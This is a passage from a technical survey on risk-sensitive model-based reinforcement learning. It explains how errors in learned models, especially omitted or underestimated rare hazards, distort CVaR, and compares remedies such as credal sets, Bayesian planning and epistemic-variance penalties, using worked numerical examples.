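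The mean and standard deviation σ constrain CVaR less tightly as α shrinks. CVaR can lie anywhere from almost at the mean to σ · √((1 − α)/α) below it, a range one standard deviation wide at α = 0.5, three at 0.1 and about ten at 0.01. Kastner and colleagues tested at α = 0.5, where the two moments are still fairly informative.

The frozen lake is also an unusually favourable case for moment matching. Without discounting, an episode there can return only −1, 0 or 1, so the mean and the mean square determine the probabilities of all three returns, and therefore CVaR at every level. Success on this task is weak evidence that moment matching would work where a rare loss can take many sizes. The paper leaves open how well matched statistics perform on risk measures outside its theorem.

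### A practical loss that can erase a hazard

In a large environment, nobody can calculate the true return statistics, so the practical version takes them from the critic. For each recorded transition from s to s′, the model samples its own next state s̃ from the same state and action. The loss is

E[ ‖ψ(s′) − ψ(s̃)‖² ],

where ψ(s) is the list of statistics that the critic predicts for state s.

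When a model assigns probabilities to several next states, this loss can train it to predict only one of them. Suppose the robot falls with a true probability of 0.1, and the model gives the fall a probability q. The loss is positive only when the recorded and sampled outcomes differ, which happens with probability 0.1 · (1 − q) + 0.9 · q. This is 0.18 for the correct model, with q = 0.1, and 0.10 for a model that never predicts a fall. Training on this loss therefore removes the fall from the model, although the data contain it at the right frequency. The same happens to any hazard with a probability below one half. With more than two possible next states, the loss is lowest when the model always predicts the state whose statistics are closest to the average.

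Voelcker et al. proved the corresponding result for the losses used to train MuZero and related agents. With a stochastic model, the one-sample loss equals the intended loss plus the variance of the predicted values, so training pushes this variance down. They correct this by drawing several next states from the model, averaging their values and subtracting an estimate of the variance. On simulated humanoid tasks, the correction clearly improved performance when the same loss trained both the model and the value function, but the tests measured only average returns.

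Maximum likelihood, by contrast, does not erase a recorded hazard as easily. The loss is infinite if a table assigns zero probability to an event that occurred, and for the fall it is lowest at exactly q = 0.1. Likelihood training wastes capacity on the snow, but it does not inherently favor models that leave out accidents.

Applying the correction to Kastner and colleagues' loss would make the model represent the risk of a fall again if the statistics are moments, but not in general if they are quantiles. Suppose the robot always gets 12 after a safe crossing and −20 after a fall. Every quantile is 12 in the first state and −20 in the second, so with a 10% chance of a fall, each quantile averages 8.8. A model that always leads to a state with a certain return of 8.8 matches these averages but contains no risk. The mean square return, however, is 169.6 for the true mixture and 77.4 for the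 certain return.

The expected shortfalls from the threshold form of CVaR would be a more suitable target. For a budget of 0, the shortfall is 0 after a safe crossing and 20 after a fall, which gives an average of 2, while the certain return of 8.8 has a shortfall of 0. Expected shortfalls average correctly over next states, and their values for all budgets together determine CVaR at every level. Using a grid of budgets would make this approximate, as it does in Bäuerle and Ott's planning method.

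The option-trading test was unlikely to reveal the flaw because its simulated prices follow geometric Brownian motion, which consists of many small moves and has no sudden crashes.

### What MuZero-type models keep

In *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) groups MuZero, EfficientZero and TD-MPC2 as models that retain only what the Bellman equation needs. The grouping is rough because, as Voelcker et al. note, many later systems, including EfficientZero and TD-MPC2, add a loss that trains the predicted latent state to resemble the encoding of the next observation. This loss keeps more information about the environment, but it doesn't recover the tail if the model predicts a single next state. The best single prediction under squared error is the average encoding, which mixes an upright robot with a fallen one.

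Voelcker et al. prove, however, that under continuity conditions a deterministic model can always predict a single latent state with exactly the right expected value. For the crossing, the model could predict a state worth 8.8, such as one in which the robot is upright but about three minutes late. This result supports the common use of deterministic models by risk-neutral agents. But the model then predicts a delay in place of a possible fall, which hides the risk unless separate return distributions record it, as in RiskZero.

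In practice, these models don't fully achieve value equivalence either. *What model does MuZero learn?* tested trained agents on two control tasks and an Atari game, all without randomness. Over short horizons, the model predicted the value of the agent's own policy almost perfectly, but the error grew steadily with the length of the rollout. A planner that switches to CVaR needs a statistic that a MuZero-type model wasn't trained to preserve, and even the model's averages become less reliable over longer rollouts.

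### Several rewards instead of one

Expected values can preserve information about the tail if the agent learns them for enough different rewards. Suppose a crossing can lead to a fall, worth −20, or to one of two other states, worth 4 and 12. Probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 give a mean of 8.8, and so do 0, 0.4 and 0.6, but CVaR at 0.1 is −20 in the first case and 4 in the second. A second reward that pays 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise has an expected value of 0.1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the two expected values determine all three.

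Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, prove a general version of this. In a finite environment with randomness, the values for a set of goals that span the state space determine the true transition probabilities. The proof requires at least as many goals as states, though fewer can be enough in practice. In a grid of four rooms, their method recovered the transitions almost perfectly from 4 goals when wind sometimes moved the agent, and from 20 when the agent could be teleported.

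A developer who knows which accidents matter could therefore add a reward signal for each and train a value-aware model on all the signals. But the learned values would have to be very accurate. A fall with a probability of 0.001 changes the expected value of its signal by only 0.001, so a larger error could hide it.

### Targets from the same data

Every loss in this section depends on recorded transitions, and the practical loss of Kastner and colleagues also depends on a critic trained on them. If the critic is wrong about the tail, the model learns to reproduce the critic's error. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026) warns that a learned distribution can be narrow or wide for reasons unrelated to how much real outcomes vary. It proposes finding states where the predicted distributions imply clearly different risks for two actions, then checking those differences with repeated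 real rollouts. A developer could run the same check on a critic before using its statistics as targets.

Giving more weight to important events helps only if the data contain them. In their grid world, Wang and colleagues gave extra weight to the moments when the agent picks up the key or opens the door. This cut the prediction error for these events to a third, but planning success rose only from 75% to 79%, which is within the noise. Giving more weight to the relevant parts of the state instead lowered success to 35%. Leaving out the irrelevant parts lowered it to 4%, because the rollouts drifted away from the training data.

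Another of their models learned from 12,000 random transitions, which rarely included a pickup. Its average errors were small, but it failed to predict that the agent would be carrying the key after picking it up, so the planner treated the goal as unreachable and never succeeded. If an event never occurs in the data, no choice of loss can help. For world models that a language model writes as code, Aguilar Martín (2026) proved in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* that no score computed only on the sampled transitions can distinguish a model that omits such an event from the true one. The missing information must come from a specification or prior knowledge.

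## How errors in rare-event probabilities change CVaR

Even if the data contain a rare event, a learned model will usually get its probability slightly wrong. This error changes the mean return only in proportion to its size, so an agent that maximises the mean can often tolerate it, but CVaR magnifies the error.

### A one-step example

Xinyi Ni and Lifeng Lai, in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, show this with an action that returns 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. If p is at most α, all the zeros fall into the worst fraction α of outcomes and make up p/α of it, so

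CVaR = 1 − p/α.

An error of ε in p changes the mean by ε and CVaR by ε/α, provided that the wrong probability is also at most α. For example, take α = 0.05 and a model that gives the bad outcome a quarter of its true probability:

| | True p = 0.02 | Modelled p = 0.005 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.98 | 0.995 | 0.015 |
| CVaR at 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Suppose the agent could instead take a guaranteed return of 0.8. An agent that maximises the mean takes the gamble under either probability, so the error doesn't lower its expected return. An agent that maximises CVaR should refuse the gamble, because the gamble's true CVaR is 0.60, but with this model it accepts.

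Errors in p are magnified only below α. Once p exceeds α, the tail consists entirely of zeros and CVaR is 0. A model that predicts p = 0.1 when the true value is 0.3 is wrong about the mean by 0.2 but exactly right about CVaR at α = 0.05. An agent that compares actions by CVaR therefore can't distinguish an action with p = 0.1 from one with p = 0.3. When the true and modelled probabilities lie on opposite sides of α, only the part of the error below α affects CVaR. With a true p of 0.3 and a modelled p of 0.02, CVaR is wrong by (0.05 − 0.02)/0.05 = 0.6.

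If the model omits the bad outcome altogether, its CVaR estimate is too high by p/α, or by 1 if p is greater than α. For a hazard with a probability of 0.001, the error at α = 0.05 is only 0.02. Lowering α to 0.001 to concentrate on this hazard increases the error to 1, the full range of returns, because the true CVaR falls to 0 while the model's estimate stays at 1.

### Errors over many steps

A simulation lemma limits how much the value of a policy can differ between two models. Ni and Lai prove one for static CVaR. If all returns lie between −B and B and a run has H steps, then

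| CVaR in the model − true CVaR | ≤ (2B/α) · Σ E[ TV(s, a) ],

where the sum runs over the H steps. TV(s, a) is the total variation distance between the true and modelled distributions of the next state, and E averages over the states and actions that the policy reaches. This average can use either the real environment or the model, because the lemma treats the two alike.

The proof starts from the threshold form of CVaR. For any relevant threshold b, the shortfall of a run lies between 0 and 2B. The proof then replaces the true environment with the model one step at a time. Each replacement changes the expected shortfall by at most 2B times the average distance at that step, so the total change is at most 2B times the sum of these distances. The threshold form multiplies the expected shortfall by 1/α. The proof also covers policies that depend on past rewards, such as those that track a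 running budget.

At α = 1 the lemma bounds the error in the mean, and the bound for CVaR is exactly 1/α times as large. Suppose that returns lie between −20 and 20 and that a run has ten steps, each with an average distance of 0.001, so that the distances sum to 0.01. The model's mean is then within 0.4 points of the true mean, but its CVaR at 0.05 could be off by 8 points. If the distance per step is 0.005, the sum equals α and the bound on the CVaR error is 40 points, the whole range of returns. The lemma then gives no information about CVaR, although it still guarantees that the mean is within 2 points of the true value. The one-step example reaches the bound exactly, so the factor 1/α cannot be improved in general.

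Counting transitions rarely gives a useful guarantee of this kind. Ni and Lai use a standard inequality to bound the error in transition probabilities estimated by counting. With 100 states, four actions, ten steps and 100,000 episodes, consider an action that the agent has tried 10,000 times in a state. The inequality guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the distance between the estimated and true probabilities is at most 0.068. This bound already exceeds α = 0.05 for a single step. The actual error will often be much smaller, but the inequality doesn't guarantee this.

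Bounds for the mean can also be loose. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derive one for deterministic environments with a learned reward:

error in the return ≤ e_r/(1 − γ) + e_d · γ·L_r·(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)·(1 − γ·L_f·(1 + L_π))].

Here e_r is the largest error in a predicted reward and e_d the largest distance between a predicted and a true next state. L_f, L_r and L_π limit how quickly the next state, the reward and the policy's action can change with their inputs. The bound held in all 525 test cases. The median error was about 1.5% of the bound, but in a few cases the error exceeded 99% of it.

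Timor and colleagues tested only ordinary returns, so the typical looseness of such bounds may not carry over to CVaR. A fall through the ice is close to the worst case that these bounds describe, since a single transition determines most of the return. Their bound also has no term for the probability of a fall, because it is for deterministic environments, where each action has only one outcome.

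### Errors in the size of returns

Errors in the predicted size of returns change CVaR less than errors in their probabilities. If every predicted return is wrong by at most 1 point, CVaR is wrong by at most 1 point at any α, because the reweighted probabilities still sum to 1. The error grows only if the mistakes are concentrated in the tail.

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, prove a result of this kind for a critic that predicts quantiles. If δ is the root-mean-square error over all quantiles, then

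error in CVaR ≤ δ/√α.

In the worst case, the whole squared error lies in the tail, where its average is δ²/α. Taking the square root gives the bound δ/√α. At α = 0.05, this multiplies δ by about 4.5 instead of 20.

They use this to compare two kinds of safety limit. Their agent maximises reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit of 25, so the bad tail is the upper tail of the cost distribution. With δ = 2 and α = 0.05, if the critic's estimate of the cost's CVaR is within the limit, the true CVaR is at most 25 + 2/√0.05, or about 34. If only the critic's estimate of the mean cost is within the limit, the true CVaR is guaranteed only to be at most (25 + 2)/0.05 = 540.

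δ measures the distance from the true quantiles, which can't be computed from the training loss. A critic can fit the model's returns perfectly and still be wrong about the environment. In the one-step example, such a critic predicts a return of 1 at the levels from 0.005 to 0.02, where the true quantile is 0. The root-mean-square error δ is √0.015, or about 0.12. The bound on the CVaR error is then 0.55, and the actual error is 0.30. A δ of around 0.03 could come from harmless noise in every quantile or from omitting a disaster that happens once in a thousand runs.

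Keswani and colleagues' agent raises or lowers the penalty for high costs according to the CVaR of recent real episodes, so mistakes in the critic don't affect this adjustment. The agent had the lowest cost in seven of ten simulated tasks. An offline agent can't adjust the penalty this way because it has no such episodes.

The difference between the two kinds of error also appears in Ni and Lai's learning guarantees. They bound the regret, which is the total over all episodes of how far the CVaR of the agent's policy falls short of the best possible. With honest feedback, the main part of the regret due to learning the rewards grows as 1/√α. The part due to learning the transitions grows as 1/α, and so does the part caused by an adversary who flips some of the human comparisons, because the resulting errors can concentrate in the tail.

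In the simulations, regret over 6,000 episodes was about 2,600 to 2,700 points when the agent knew the transition probabilities, and 890 to 977 points higher when it had to learn them. The experiments used only α = 0.2, so they confirm that learning the transitions adds regret of its own, but not that this added regret grows as 1/α.

### What a tail objective protects against

The same factor of 1/α that magnifies errors can also provide protection. Suppose that no trajectory is more than c times as likely in reality as in the model, for the policy in question. The true distribution is then a reweighting of the model's distribution in which no weight exceeds c. CVaR at level 1/c is the lowest mean that any such reweighting can produce, so

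true mean ≥ the model's CVaR at level 1/c.

For the true CVaR at some level β, the argument uses two reweightings. The first turns the model into reality and multiplies probabilities by at most c. The second picks out the true tail and multiplies them by at most 1/β. Together they multiply by at most c/β, so

true CVaR at β ≥ the model's CVaR at level β/c.

When c = 4 and β = 0.05, the model's CVaR at 0.25 is a lower bound on the true mean, and its CVaR at 0.0125 is a lower bound on the true CVaR at 0.05. The one-step example has c = 4 because the true probability, 0.02, is four times the model's 0.005. The model's CVaR at 0.25 is 1 − 0.005/0.25 = 0.98, which equals the true mean. Its CVaR at 0.0125 is 1 − 0.005/0.0125 = 0.6, which equals the true CVaR at 0.05. Since both bounds are equalities in this example, neither can be tightened in general.

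An agent that maximises the model's CVaR at 0.05 gets less protection than that setting suggests. In the example, this CVaR is 0.9, which is the true CVaR at 0.2, so the agent's objective covers the worst fifth of outcomes rather than the intended worst twentieth. To get the intended caution, the agent has to know c and lower α accordingly.

A large correction is needed only when the model underestimates the probability of bad trajectories. If the model puts the chance of the bad outcome at 0.1 when the true chance is 0.02, only the good outcome is more likely in reality than in the model, by a factor of 0.98/0.9, or about 1.09. The bounds hold with c = 1.09, but the agent may turn down good gambles.

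The ratio for a trajectory is the product of the ratios for its transitions, since the policy's action probabilities are the same under the model and the real system. If the model underestimates the probability of each fall by a factor of four and a fall ends the run, c is still about 4. But if the robot can get up and falls three times, c is about 4³ = 64, and bounding the true CVaR at level 0.05 requires the model's CVaR at level 0.05/64, or about 0.0008.

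Nested CVaR applies the cap of 1/α to each transition instead of to the whole trajectory. At level 0.25 the cap is 4, so nested CVaR gives a lower bound on the true mean no matter how many transitions have the fourfold error.

### Outcomes with zero probability

If the model gives a possible outcome a probability of zero, no finite c exists. The table shows how the protection disappears as the modelled probability shrinks. The true probability stays at 0.02, so the true CVaR at 0.05 is 0.60.

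| Modelled p | Model's CVaR at 0.05 | c | Level that bounds the true CVaR at 0.05 | Rollouts for ten in that tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 4 | 0.0125 | 800 |
| 0.001 | 0.98 | 20 | 0.0025 | 4,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.998 | 200 | 0.00025 | 40,000 |
| 0 | 1 | none | none | none |

In the last row the model's CVaR is 1 at every level, so lowering α has no effect. A normal distribution is only slightly better. If the robot actually slides into the canal once in a thousand steps, and the canal is 20 standard deviations from the mean prediction, c is at least 10⁸⁵.

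CVaR by definition limits how much weight a rare event can receive. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) applies CVaR to a statistical problem with data from several environments, where an environment with probability p can receive a weight of at most p/α, which is zero if p is zero. The method can therefore emphasise a rare shift between environments, but not one that never occurs in its data. It may not fully protect against even a recorded shift, because the noise may behave differently in the new environment.

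Optimising CVaR makes an agent robust to errors in its model if the model includes every bad outcome and underestimates the probability of each by at most a known factor, and the agent divides α by that factor. It does not protect the agent from a hazard that the model omits. Usual practice lies between these cases, because developers tend to choose α according to how much risk they accept and make no allowance for model error. Even so, researchers often say that optimising CVaR makes an agent robust to model errors. Foffano and colleagues, for example, justify AD-RRL this way, citing the worst-case form of CVaR.

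Experiments in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggest that modelling uncertainty separately helps. The paper's method uses Bayesian estimates to represent what the agent doesn't yet know, and it combines an inner and an outer risk measure. In a coin-tossing task, agents learned in 20 stages and then faced a set of altered environments. For most of the stages, the method had a lower cost in the worst environment than nested CVaR did. It kept some of this advantage even when the outer risk measure was the ordinary mean. The results for an inventory problem were similar.

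### Allowing for a difference instead of a ratio

A bound on the difference between two distributions can cover hazards that the model omits. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, assume that the cumulative probabilities of the true and modelled returns differ by at most ε. They work with costs. For returns, and with m as the lowest possible return, their bound becomes

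true CVaR at α ≥ (ε/α) · m + (1 − ε/α) · (the model's CVaR at α − ε).

The bound assumes that a fraction ε of all runs has the worst possible return, m, and that the rest of the tail consists of the model's worst runs. If ε is at least α, every run in the tail has return m, so the bound is m.

In the one-step example, ε is 0.015 and m is 0. The lower bound is 0.7 times the model's CVaR at 0.035, which equals 0.6, the true value. The corresponding upper bound is 1. So without knowing the true probability, one could conclude the true CVaR is between 0.6 and 1. If the model omits the bad outcome, the case where the ratio method gave no answer, ε is 0.02 and the lower bound is again the true value, 0.6 · 1 = 0.6.

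The bound is hard to apply because neither ε nor m comes from the model. Pariente and Indelman developed it for a planner that has both an accurate but slow model and a simplified, fast one. The planner can measure the difference between them in advance and use the fast model while acting. Someone with a learned model has no accurate one to compare it with. Pariente and Indelman, like Ni and Lai, also add up the differences over the steps of a run, so the bound may become useless over long horizons, although steps at which the two models agree add nothing.

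To get tighter bounds, Pariente and Indelman also suggest replacing m with the worst return among the simulated runs. This isn't safe if the fast model omits a hazard. In the example, every simulated return would be 1, so m and the bound would both be 1, although the true CVaR is 0.6. They state that this version holds with high probability, but the example contradicts that. In their illustration, the method separates a safe path with a cost of about 2 from a path through an obstacle with a cost of about 200, because the simplified model still includes the collision.

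*Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) applies a similar correction in a controller. It computes a lower bound on CVaR from samples, then lowers that bound further to allow for a given gap between the estimated and true distributions, such as between a simulator and the real world.

Using a finite number of rollouts adds a separate error. With 1,000 rollouts, the difference between the sampled and exact cumulative probabilities stays within 0.039 at 95% confidence. At α = 0.05, a guaranteed lower bound on CVaR must therefore treat 77% of the tail as if it had the worst possible return. Reducing that share to 10% takes about 60,000 rollouts, and the bound still accounts only for sampling error.

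These bounds also hold only if there is a worst possible return. Otherwise, a very unlikely event can have a large effect. Suppose the only restriction is that the mean squared loss is at most 1. An event with a probability of 0.0001 can then cause a loss as large as 100 points. Omitting such an event changes the mean by 0.01 and CVaR at 0.05 by 0.2. If no loss could exceed 1 point, omitting it would change CVaR by only 0.002. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* analyses such heavy-tailed cases in general and proves that its bound grows with the error at the best possible rate.

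The same paper also estimates CVaR from data that an adversary has partly corrupted, using a method that limits the influence of extreme values. This makes sense if the extremes are likely to be false, but in a robot's records the most extreme value may be the only real accident.

### How much data the tail requires

If the model's only error comes from having too few samples, the effect on CVaR is smaller than the factor 1/α suggests, because the observed frequency of a rare event varies less between datasets than that of a common one. With n samples, the standard error of the frequency is about √(p/n). If p equals α, dividing by α gives an error in CVaR of about 1/√(αn). For α = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the standard error is 0.0022 for the probability and 0.044 for CVaR. To keep the error in CVaR constant, n has to grow in proportion to 1/α rather than 1/α². For systematic errors, such as those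 from unrepresentative data or a network with too little capacity, the full factor of 1/α applies.

Wang and colleagues prove that the factor 1/√α is unavoidable for an agent that learns by trial and error. They compare two actions that fail with probabilities α and α − ε. The first has a CVaR of 0 and the second has a CVaR of ε/α, but telling them apart takes on the order of α/ε² trials. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the CVaRs are 0 and 0.2, and the agent needs roughly 500 trials.

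For an environment with S states, A actions and returns between 0 and 1, they show that any algorithm can have regret of at least order √(SAK/α) after K episodes. Their algorithm guarantees regret of at most order (1/α) · √(SAK), ignoring logarithms and smaller terms. At α = 0.05, this is about 4.5 times the lower bound. The algorithm matches the lower bound if returns are continuously distributed, with a density that never falls below some positive value.

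A hazard typically violates this condition. A robot that either delivers its parcel or breaks has almost no returns in between, so the α-quantile can be very hard to estimate. Wang and colleagues give the example of a fair coin that pays 0 or 1. The sample median is equally likely to be 0 or 1, however large the sample is. They leave open whether an algorithm could reach the lower limit without estimating the quantile.

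Nested CVaR needs even more data. Deng and colleagues assume a generative model, which here means a simulator of the true environment that returns a next state for any state and action. The agent draws the same number of samples for every state-action pair, estimates the next-state probabilities by counting, and plans with nested CVaR. The table gives the total number of samples needed to come within Δ of the best value in every state, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

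| Objective | Samples that can be necessary | Samples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | SA / ((1 − γ)³ · Δ²) | the same |
| Nested CVaR, α at least γ | SA / ((1 − γ)³ · Δ²) | the same |
| Nested CVaR, any α | (1 − γα) · SA / (α · (1 − γ)⁴ · Δ²) | SA / (α² · (1 − γ)⁴ · Δ²) |

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.05, nested CVaR needs between about 1,900 and 40,000 times as many samples as the mean. Part of this increase comes from an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here. Deng and colleagues prove that this factor is unavoidable for a fixed α below γ. The lower and upper limits differ by a factor of about 1/α, and they don't know whether that gap can be closed.

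The formulas for a general α go to infinity as α approaches zero, but the problem becomes simpler once α is small enough. Let p_min be the smallest non-zero probability of any transition. If α is at most p_min, CVaR at each step is the value of the worst possible next state, whatever its exact probability. The agent therefore only has to see that state once for each combination of state and action. With S states and A actions, this takes on the order of SA/p_min samples, regardless of how accurate the values need to be. For example, with 1,000 combinations and p_min = 0.001, about 9,900 samples of each are enough to see every combination's worst next state with 95% confidence. If a worst state is missing from the samples, the agent plans as if it didn't exist, and the resulting loss may be large.

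Few real problems meet these conditions. Nobody can send a robot onto every patch of ice thousands of times to see whether the ice breaks, and a fixed dataset contains very few samples of some actions. The calculation also requires a known p_min. Without one, no number of safe crossings can rule out a hazard too rare to have appeared yet.

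## Planning for hazards that the data rarely or never show

An event with a probability of 0.001 is absent from 1,000 independent samples about 37% of the time, and the best-fitting model then assigns it zero probability. To avoid such a hazard, a planner needs either data that contain it or a way to allow for probabilities that the data haven't ruled out.

Large neural models have the same weakness. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested Vista and GEM, two models that predict driving video, on 100 dashcam recordings of accidents. Both models had learned almost entirely from drives that ended safely. Each received a single frame and the path that the car actually took. When the frame came from half a second before the impact, Vista predicted a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. In many of the other predictions, the car left its prescribed path or the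 gap to the other vehicle stopped closing, and sometimes the other vehicle vanished.

### A short road with three hazards

In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (October 2026) tested a planner that uses a credal set, the set of all distributions that remain plausible given the data. In the test, a car drives across a grid with 64 free cells. It loses 1 point per step and gains 40 for reaching the goal. If it crashes, it loses 8 points for that step instead of 1, and the drive ends. Six hazard cells, in three rows of two, lie across the direct road, and entering any of them causes a crash with probability 0.1.

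| Route | Steps | Hazard cells | Chance of a crash | Mean return | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short road | 8 | 3 | 27% | 20.4 | about −12 |
| Detour | 26 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |

The agents plan offline from a table of counts. The data contain 1,000 crash-free entries into every ordinary cell, but only k entries into each hazard cell, with k between 1 and 50. For each k, the team drew 150 datasets and drove each planned route 1,000 times.

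A repeat of the test used a grid with 8,126 free cells, where the hazard is a belt twelve rows deep with a crash probability of 0.012 in each cell. The direct road takes 91 steps and ends in a crash 13.5% of the time, while the detour takes 136 steps. With 300 points for reaching the goal and a loss of 40 for a crash, the mean returns are close, at 169.4 for the direct road and 164 for the detour.

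| Agent | Small map | Large map |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the mean with best-fitting probabilities | Crashes on about 27% of drives | Crashes on about 13% of drives at every k |
| Maximises CVaR at 0.1 with best-fitting probabilities | Takes the short road until the data contain a crash | Crosses the belt up to k = 67 and is safe from k = 167 |
| Maximises CVaR at 0.1 over the credal set | Never crashes | Never crashes |

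On the small map, the second agent rejects the short road once the estimated chance of a crash exceeds about 4%. With 20 observations per cell, one recorded crash on the route is enough for the agent to reject it. If no crash was recorded, the model predicts a return of 32 for the road, with no tail of low returns.

On the large map, recording some crashes may not be enough to keep the planner out of the hazard belt. At k = 67, about 45% of the hazard cells have no crash in the data, just by chance. The belt is about 27 cells wide, so the planner can probably find a path through cells with no recorded crashes. At k = 90, it still crossed the belt with 73% of the datasets. A planner that searches for the safest-looking route will tend to find the places where the data are misleading.

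### The largest plausible crash probability

Löhr and colleagues build the credal set from relative likelihood. A crash probability p counts as plausible if it makes the recorded data at least c times as likely as the best-fitting probability does. After k safe entries and no crash, the best fit is p = 0, which makes the record certain. Any other p gives it a probability of (1 − p)^k, so the plausible values are those with

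(1 − p)^k ≥ c, or p ≤ 1 − c^(1/k).

For k = 20 and c = 0.05, the upper limit is 0.14. The experiment used c = 0.15, which gives a narrower set. The table also includes the Bayes' rule estimate, 1/(k + 2), which assumes that every crash probability was equally likely beforehand.

| Safe entries, no crash | Best fit | Bayesian estimate, uniform prior | Largest plausible p, c = 0.15 | Largest plausible p, c = 0.05 |
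|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.045 (1/22) | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0019 | 0.0030 |

When no crash has been recorded, the cut excludes any crash probability that would give a crash-free record a chance below c. If the true crash probability is 0.1, 20 entries will all be safe 12% of the time, and the upper limit of 0.09 will then be slightly too low. With the lower cut of 0.05, the set would still include the true value.

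To plan with these intervals, the agent uses a running budget, as in Bäuerle and Ott's method. It works backwards through the drive and, for each cell, assumes whichever end of the interval gives the larger expected shortfall. This choice can make a zero probability positive, which CVaR's reweighting never does.

An ensemble like the one in 1R2R offers no such protection, because tables fitted to the same 20 safe entries all give a crash zero probability. The predictions of neural networks may still differ slightly because the networks start from different initial weights, but Löhr and colleagues object that this difference depends on the training procedure.

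In a simulated hospital triage test, the training data contained only about six septic patients from a group with unusual symptoms, and sending a septic patient home had a cost of 20. A decision rule using an ensemble's intervals was too cautious and admitted nearly everyone to intensive care, at roughly three times the mean cost. Compared with an ordinary classifier, using intervals based on the number of similar patients in the data reduced the average of the worst costs from 10.2 to 6.7, while raising the mean cost only from 1.63 to 1.97. The protection held even when the training data contained no septic patients from the unusual group.

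### Refusing safe roads

Crash rates alone can't show whether the credal agent recognises a hazard or just avoids unfamiliar cells. If the six hazard cells on the small map were safe, the short road would return 32 on every drive, 18 points more than the detour. Under its objective, the agent would still need about 77 safe entries into each of these cells before it took the short road. The experiment stopped at 50, so the agent would have taken the detour in every test even if there had been no danger. On the large map, it would need more than 900 entries per cell, and the tests stopped at 400.

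An agent that learns online could collect the missing observations, but an offline agent would keep paying the 18 points.

The agent also needs plenty of data on the detour. Löhr and colleagues point out that even 1,000 safe entries leave each ordinary cell with a plausible crash probability of 0.0019, which adds up to 4.6% over the 25 cells on the way. With only 100 entries per ordinary cell, the worst-case chance of a crash would be 38% on the detour, compared with 30% on the short road if each hazard cell had 20 safe entries. A crash late in a long drive also brings a larger penalty, so the agent would take the short road through the hazard.

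Part of this pessimism comes from treating every cell separately. Each cell's upper limit is plausible on its own, but all 25 together would make the data only 0.15²⁵ (about 10⁻²¹) times as likely as the best fit does. A planner could avoid this by assuming that similar cells have the same crash probability. But it would then assign a thin patch of ice the low crash probability estimated from the thick ice around it.

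### Planning with a belief over models

A Bayesian planner gives every possible model a probability instead of sorting models into plausible and implausible ones. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR to this belief:

V(s) = max over a of CVaR_α over models T of [ r + γ · E_T[V(s′)] ].

The agent averages over the randomness within each model and then over the worst fraction α of models. The earlier ice crossing returns 12, or −20 if the robot falls. Suppose the agent starts with a uniform prior over the fall probability and uses α = 0.1. After ten safe crossings, the mean fall probability in the worst tenth of its belief is 0.26, so the crossing is worth 3.8 and the agent chooses a dry path that returns 7. After 20 safe crossings, that mean falls to 0.145 and the crossing is worth 7.4, so the agent crosses the ice.

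Wang and Zhou prove that the difference from the true value shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. The agent therefore becomes less cautious as it learns, without anyone adjusting α. But it is neutral towards risks with known odds, so a well-informed agent would take the short road in the driving task and crash on 27% of drives.

With a uniform prior, the estimated danger depends on how finely the model divides up the outcomes. Wang and Zhou's prior is equivalent to one imaginary observation of every next state in the model's table. If the table lists 100 next states and 20 real crossings all led to the same one, the other 99 together have a probability of 83%, although most of them may be physically impossible. A fall, as one of the 99, has a probability of only 1/120, compared with 1/22 if the table listed just two next states.

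The equation also redraws the model at every step, as if the ice could change between crossings. Bayes-adaptive planning keeps the model fixed during a run and updates the belief after each observation. After 20 safe crossings, the chance of ten more is 21/31, or 68%, with a fixed model and (21/22)¹⁰, or 63%, with a new draw each time. A Bayes-adaptive planner can also value an action for the information it provides, such as a cautious step onto the edge of the ice.

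In 2021, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes proposed a Bayes-adaptive planner that maximises the CVaR of the total return, which accounts for both bad luck and an unfavourable model. This requires a lot of computation because the belief becomes part of the state, so the planner has to consider every record of successes and failures it might accumulate. Learning from failure also doesn't help if the first failure breaks the robot.

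### Penalties on epistemic variance

It is cheaper to summarise the belief by a variance. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, derived a Bellman equation for how much a policy's value varies between plausible models:

U(s) = γ² · u(s) + γ² · E[U(s′)].

The local term u(s) is the total variance of the next state's value minus the average variance within each model, which leaves the variance due to uncertainty about the model. The result is exact if the uncertainties about different states and actions are independent and no run visits a state twice. Earlier equations gave only an upper bound. An agent can subtract a penalty based on U when learning offline, or add a bonus based on U when exploring.

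For a single crossing, ignoring the discount factor, the terms are:

| Belief about a fall | Total variance | Average within models | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model gives 0.1 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 0 |
| One model in ten gives 1, the others 0 | 92.2 | 0 | 92.2 |
| Uniform prior, then 20 safe crossings | 44.4 | 42.5 | 1.9 |
| Ensemble of tables fitted to the same 20 safe crossings | 0 | 0 | 0 |

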